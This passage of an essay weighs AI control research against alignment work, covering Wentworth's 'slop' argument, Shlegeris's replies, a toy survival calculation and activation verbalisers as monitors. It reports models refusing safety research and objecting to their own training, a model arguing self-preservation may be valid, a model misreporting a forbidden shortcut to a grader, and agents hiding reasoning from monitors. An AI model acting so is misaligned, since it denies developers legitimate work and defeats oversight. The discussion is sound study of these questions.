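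Control helps least with honest errors, because the assistant isn't hiding anything and a monitor looking for bad intent has nothing to find. It still helps somewhat in practice, since a reviewer who repeats an experiment to check for sabotage will also catch an innocent bug. Shlegeris similarly says that control would deal with some dangers that don't involve scheming. But if everybody involved misunderstands a concept in the same way, repeating the experiment will give the same wrong answer.

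### Wentworth's case

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), John Wentworth argues that most of the danger from AI comes from plausible but wrong solutions. He divides the future into two stages, early transformative AI and superintelligence. He considers 2 to 20 per cent a sensible range for the chance that early systems scheme successfully, but thinks most of the risk comes from superintelligence, which he expects to kill or disempower people unless somebody solves some hard technical problems first.

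His median path to disaster involves no scheming. A company builds early transformative AI, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. The team has only worked with weaker systems, and it cannot test the answer on a superintelligence without risking everybody's lives. The team concludes that the problem is solved, and the company goes ahead.

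Wentworth describes several variations. The AI might be sycophantic and produce clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work. A researcher might ask the AI to find holes in its own proposal and receive arguments that sound good, because convincing these researchers is easier than solving the problem. Somebody with good tools might establish that the AI is not scheming, but this wouldn't show that its solution works, so a control team could do its job perfectly and the disaster would still happen.

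Adding more stages doesn't remove the difficulty, because each generation of AI has to help align a stronger one. Wentworth also doesn't expect today's methods to carry over. If a future AI's reasoning were as long and complicated as the records of a whole society, nobody could read it all. Some of that reasoning might be about deception even if the AI as a whole were well aligned.

A commenter objected that an AI at least as good at alignment research as he was would know when it was writing slop. Wentworth replied that a language model able to match an expert's research when given one prompt might imitate a mediocre researcher when given another. Predicting what a mediocre researcher would write doesn't require thinking about what a better one would say. The model could be able to do good work and never do it, without deceiving anybody.

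Another commenter asked whether AIs that made verified breakthroughs in physics or biology could still produce slop about alignment. Wentworth expected them to do both, because training can favour answers that appeal to reviewers' biases when nobody can check the answers. AI's results in mathematics since then fit his prediction about verified breakthroughs. There is less evidence for his prediction about alignment slop, although Fable 5's poor performance at judging proposals for safety experiments is consistent with it.

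The argument applies directly to concept translation. A wrong map that fits every case people can check is slop, and control would do little to expose it unless the assistant had made it wrong on purpose.

### Shlegeris's reply

Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but found it very unconvincing as an argument that control should receive less than, say, 20 per cent of safety research effort. He thinks preventing scheming AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research is clearly good, and that sceptics should have to show why these risks aren't a serious problem. He hasn't justified a numerical estimate of the problem's importance in detail. That estimate would depend on complicated questions, such as whether an escaped AI would push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control.

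He also clarified that control covers getting useful research out of an AI that is scheming against its developers, but not out of one that isn't. He is keen for people to work on the second problem too, but treats it as separate because he thinks it needs somewhat different techniques. In concept translation, control was therefore never supposed to ensure that a well-meaning assistant's map is right. But developers often won't know whether their assistant is scheming, so they need both kinds of work.

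Shlegeris added that slop is probably much harder to deal with if the AI is scheming. He considered an AI that occasionally lies about the answer to a numerical question that would take a person eight hours. He thought asking for its reasoning, and asking again in different words, would make it very hard for the AI to lie consistently. Wentworth replied that the lie could be a subtle mistake that anybody might naturally make, or a wrong answer that most experts believe, and either could easily recur when the question is asked again. He thought solving the problem would take more than asking twice, though it was not necessarily very hard.

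There are many natural ways to make this kind of mistake in a concept map. An honest assistant might describe an alien pattern with the nearest human category because it knows no better, and a scheming one might write an identical report on purpose.

Wentworth expects that scheming won't be the main obstacle, for several reasons. The most important systems may arrive before there are huge numbers of very capable AIs, or scheming may not develop by default. Simple methods such as reading the chain of thought may also work well enough at that level. The evaluation by Souly and colleagues modestly supports the view that scheming doesn't develop by default. AISI's more recent tests count against relying on the chain of thought, since newer models can solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

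About eight months after the original exchange, Wentworth explained why he hadn't answered Shlegeris's main reply. He thought they had found where they disagreed, but that neither had argued substantively against the other's central claim. Wentworth expects scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

### A sum with made-up risks

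One commenter tried putting numbers into Wentworth's two-stage model. People have to survive both stages, so

chance of survival = (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk).

In the commenter's example, the early risk is 10 per cent and the later risk is 99 per cent. An extra billion dollars for control cuts the early risk to 5 per cent, and an extra billion for alignment cuts the later risk to 98 per cent.

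| Extra spending | Early risk | Later risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9% |
| Control | 5% | 99% | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95% |
| Alignment | 10% | 98% | 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8% |

The commenter concluded that both are worth funding, so the model is not really a case against control research. That is fair, because control's gain of 0.05 percentage points for a billion dollars amounts to an expected four million lives in a population of eight billion. But spending the same amount on alignment would gain 0.9 points, 18 times as much, so somebody with only one billion to spend should still follow Wentworth and fund alignment.

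The result depends mainly on the commenter's assumption that the two fields are equally neglected and tractable, so that a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of survival at either stage. Doubling the odds raises a 90% chance of survival only to about 95%, but it nearly doubles a 1% chance.

If the later risk were 50 per cent, alignment would still have an advantage, but a smaller one. Survival would start at 45 per cent and rise to 47.5 per cent with the control money or 60 per cent with the alignment money. In the original example, control and alignment would do equally well if the alignment money reduced the later risk only from 99 to about 98.94 per cent. This possibility matters because Redwood Research thinks developers can control early systems without any fundamental breakthrough, while nobody knows what would solve alignment for superintelligence.

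The calculation also assumes that control has no effect on the second stage. If control allowed people to get better alignment research out of early AI, it would reduce the later risk too. Control would have to raise the chance of surviving the second stage from 1 to about 1.9 per cent to match the benefit of the alignment money. Such an improvement is conceivable if the assistant would otherwise sabotage its concept maps, but it is hard to see how control would produce it if the assistant is honest and producing slop.

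### Learning from a possible adversary

Control treats an AI as a possible adversary, while learning a model's concepts in conversation, as Kim and colleagues propose, depends on the model trying to teach them. A person can do both, just as a bank can check its staff's transactions and still learn from their advice, but the two attitudes can interfere with each other.

The AISI evaluation found that cooperation can fail without any scheming. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview frequently refused to help with safety research, but refused to help with ordinary AI research much less often. They sometimes argued that a model's wish to preserve itself could be valid, or that models should be free to report wrongdoing. They also objected to taking part in their own training without proper human approval. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed nothing similar. The refusals were open,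 so developers could at least see that they needed another assistant or a better explanation. An assistant might raise the same objections to explaining a stronger model's concepts if it knew that developers would use the explanation to change that model.

Some of the refusals came up in the researchers' everyday work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text describing the test scenarios because it did not want to assist research involving deception. On another occasion, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts automatically so that models would say they were in real use when they were being tested. Sonnet 4.5 refused, partly because this would trick models about their situation. It agreed after the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, but the Opus 4.5 preview refused even with the explanation. These are only anecdotes, but they point to a conflict. Developers often have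 to deceive a model to find out how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, and a model that cares about honesty may object.

Monitoring can also make a model less informative. OpenAI's agents wrote less reasoning once they had information about a monitor. This is a problem for control, and a bigger one for anyone trying to understand the model's reasoning.

A commenter on Wentworth's post also objected that building a huge surveillance system to extract work from many misaligned AIs could be a moral horror, which the commenter was unwilling to accept unless it was going to save the world. A co-author of Redwood's paper replied that the techniques mostly frustrate an AI's wish to take over, and that doing this isn't obviously wrong. The co-author also thought developers should try to learn what AIs want and satisfy it, for example by preserving their weights so that people could compensate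 them later. If models believed promises of compensation, control and cooperation might conflict less, but another commenter noted that people still need to work out how to make such promises credible.

### Slower work and false confidence

Restrictions slow the research down. If approvals, repeated experiments and limits on access reduced an assistant's output by a quarter, the six-month overlap in the earlier example would yield only four and a half months' worth of work, and the 1.25 months with hard concepts would yield less than one. But developers couldn't safely use an untrusted assistant without any restrictions, so they should start with those that barely slow the research, such as keeping the assistant off the open internet.

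Control might also speed up the wrong research. One commenter argued that developers would use controlled AI to build superintelligence just as eagerly as to align it, so alignment would not catch up. Another participant replied that techniques for getting honest work out of scheming AIs help developers build superintelligence faster only to the extent that the AIs would otherwise have sabotaged that work. Shlegeris thought the objection applied to almost anything that gives developers more options during this period. His answer is reasonable, but it means control doesn't by itself give safety research an advantage.

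False confidence could do much more harm. If a laboratory's assistants cause no trouble for a year, its leaders may start to trust the concept maps too, although a year without an escape is very weak evidence that a map is right. One commenter worried that preventing small disasters would also prevent the alarm that might make people careful. Shlegeris replied that the same could be said of alignment research, and that control might provide evidence of danger by catching an AI doing something bad. The commenter thought the comparison with alignment research held only for work that makes current models behave well, because methods that solved the underlying problem would not merely hide it.

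In the toy sum, control raises the chance of surviving the early stage from 90 to 95 per cent. A little false confidence would be enough to cancel that benefit. If overconfidence lowered the chance of surviving the later stage from 1 per cent to less than about 0.95 per cent, a proportional drop of only about one-twentieth, people would be worse off overall. Nobody has measured such an effect, and it may not exist. A laboratory can reduce the risk of it by requiring separate evidence that an assistant didn't cheat and that its map is correct, and by not treating either as support for the other.

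### Using verbalisers as monitors

Concept translation could also help control, since a verbaliser, a tool that puts a model's activations into English, might reveal things that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes several cases. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, 16 per cent of the time the verbaliser's text showed signs that Claude suspected a test, though Claude never wrote this. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems and less than 1 per cent in real conversations.

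In a training task for another model, Claude Mythos Preview used a kind of shortcut that its instructions had forbidden, and included a line saying that it hadn't. The verbaliser's text described this line as a way to mislead the grader. Mythos Preview never wrote about such a plan, so someone reading only its output would have had to notice the contradiction in the code.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) speculate that a verbaliser might be honest when the model isn't, because training rewards it for capturing as much of the activation as possible, whatever the model would choose to say. The verbaliser also receives only one activation at a time, so it has less opportunity to reason its way to a convincing story. Asking the model a follow-up question, by contrast, relies on the model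 to answer truthfully.

They also tested whether the verbaliser could help uncover a hidden motive. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score well with an automated grader, and to conceal this. The model put chocolate in recipes, for example, because its training documents listed chocolate among the things graders supposedly liked. An AI auditor had to discover the single motive behind dozens of such habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of investigations with the verbaliser and in less than 3 per cent without it.

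An auditor that failed this often could try again, and if ten investigations were independent, at least one would find the motive 72 to 80 per cent of the time. But investigations with the same tools probably fail for similar reasons, and somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. The choice of layer also matters. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from a later layer, the text often mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them.

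### How much a monitor gains from looking inside

A useful monitor has to distinguish a true account of an activation from a false one that sounds equally good. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one publicly released system, using the system's own reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor. This made the test easier, because the reconstructor had trained with the verbaliser and its output was compared with the real activation, which a person could not read. The true account scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a fluent account that differed by a single false claim only 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

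That second test had only 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the real figure could be close to chance or noticeably better. The false claims were also only about the conversation, not what the model intended. The experimental result supports Šekrst and Geld's argument that a description can identify an activation without explaining it.

Activations may also add less than people hope when the transcript already contains most of the information. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, studied monitors that output a score instead of text. They asked models whether people in online anecdotes had behaved badly, with and without a hint about what the user thought. A monitor then had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer, a direct test for flattery. The models wrote no reasoning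 that could reveal this.

Monitors with access to the original activations ranked a random case of flattery above a random ordinary case 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Other monitors did nearly as well after the researchers changed the transcript's format or added an instruction, and ran it through the model again. Across this test and another on hidden instructions in code submissions, the original activations improved performance by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They helped more when rewording the question changed the model's behaviour.

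These results don't show that looking inside a model is useless, because the alternative monitors also used the model's activations, though not the ones that produced the original answer. A hint in a prompt is also visible to anyone who reads the prompt, whereas a hidden objective may not appear in the transcript at all. The cases that matter most for scheming are those the transcript doesn't settle, and as Denamganaï argues, these are the only cases where a monitor that reads internals can do better than one that reads the transcript.

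Verbalisers take too much compute to use for more than spot checks. They write about 500 tokens of explanation for each activation, so Fraser-Taliante and colleagues consider it impractical to examine every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Developers also cannot use the method on every token during a large training run. They could watch everything with monitors that need less compute and use a verbaliser on whatever looks suspicious, but this would miss a plan that never triggered those monitors.

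Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with an implanted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, which the model may be unable to describe even though other tools can detect it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) notes that verbalisers can use only the information in the activations they receive. It proposes instead querying the assistant's own model in a separate observer role. The observer has to report honestly on the assistant, so this approach relies on some of the cooperation that control tries not to depend on.

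Verbalisers could still lengthen the control window, especially if developers switch to models that reason without writing out their thoughts. In the earlier example, that switch cut the overlap from six months to about four. If a reliable verbaliser raised legibility back to 40 and control to 50, the overlap would return to six months. Current tools are too unreliable for us to assume an improvement of that size, but even a modest one would help if it applied to both windows.

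The extension might not last far beyond the point where the AI's concepts become alien, because a verbaliser has to describe them in human words. The verbaliser could still flag a familiar warning sign, such as a suspicion of being tested, in a model whose other concepts nobody understood. But if the model represented a plan against its developers using concepts that no human phrase fits, the verbaliser might describe the plan as something harmless.
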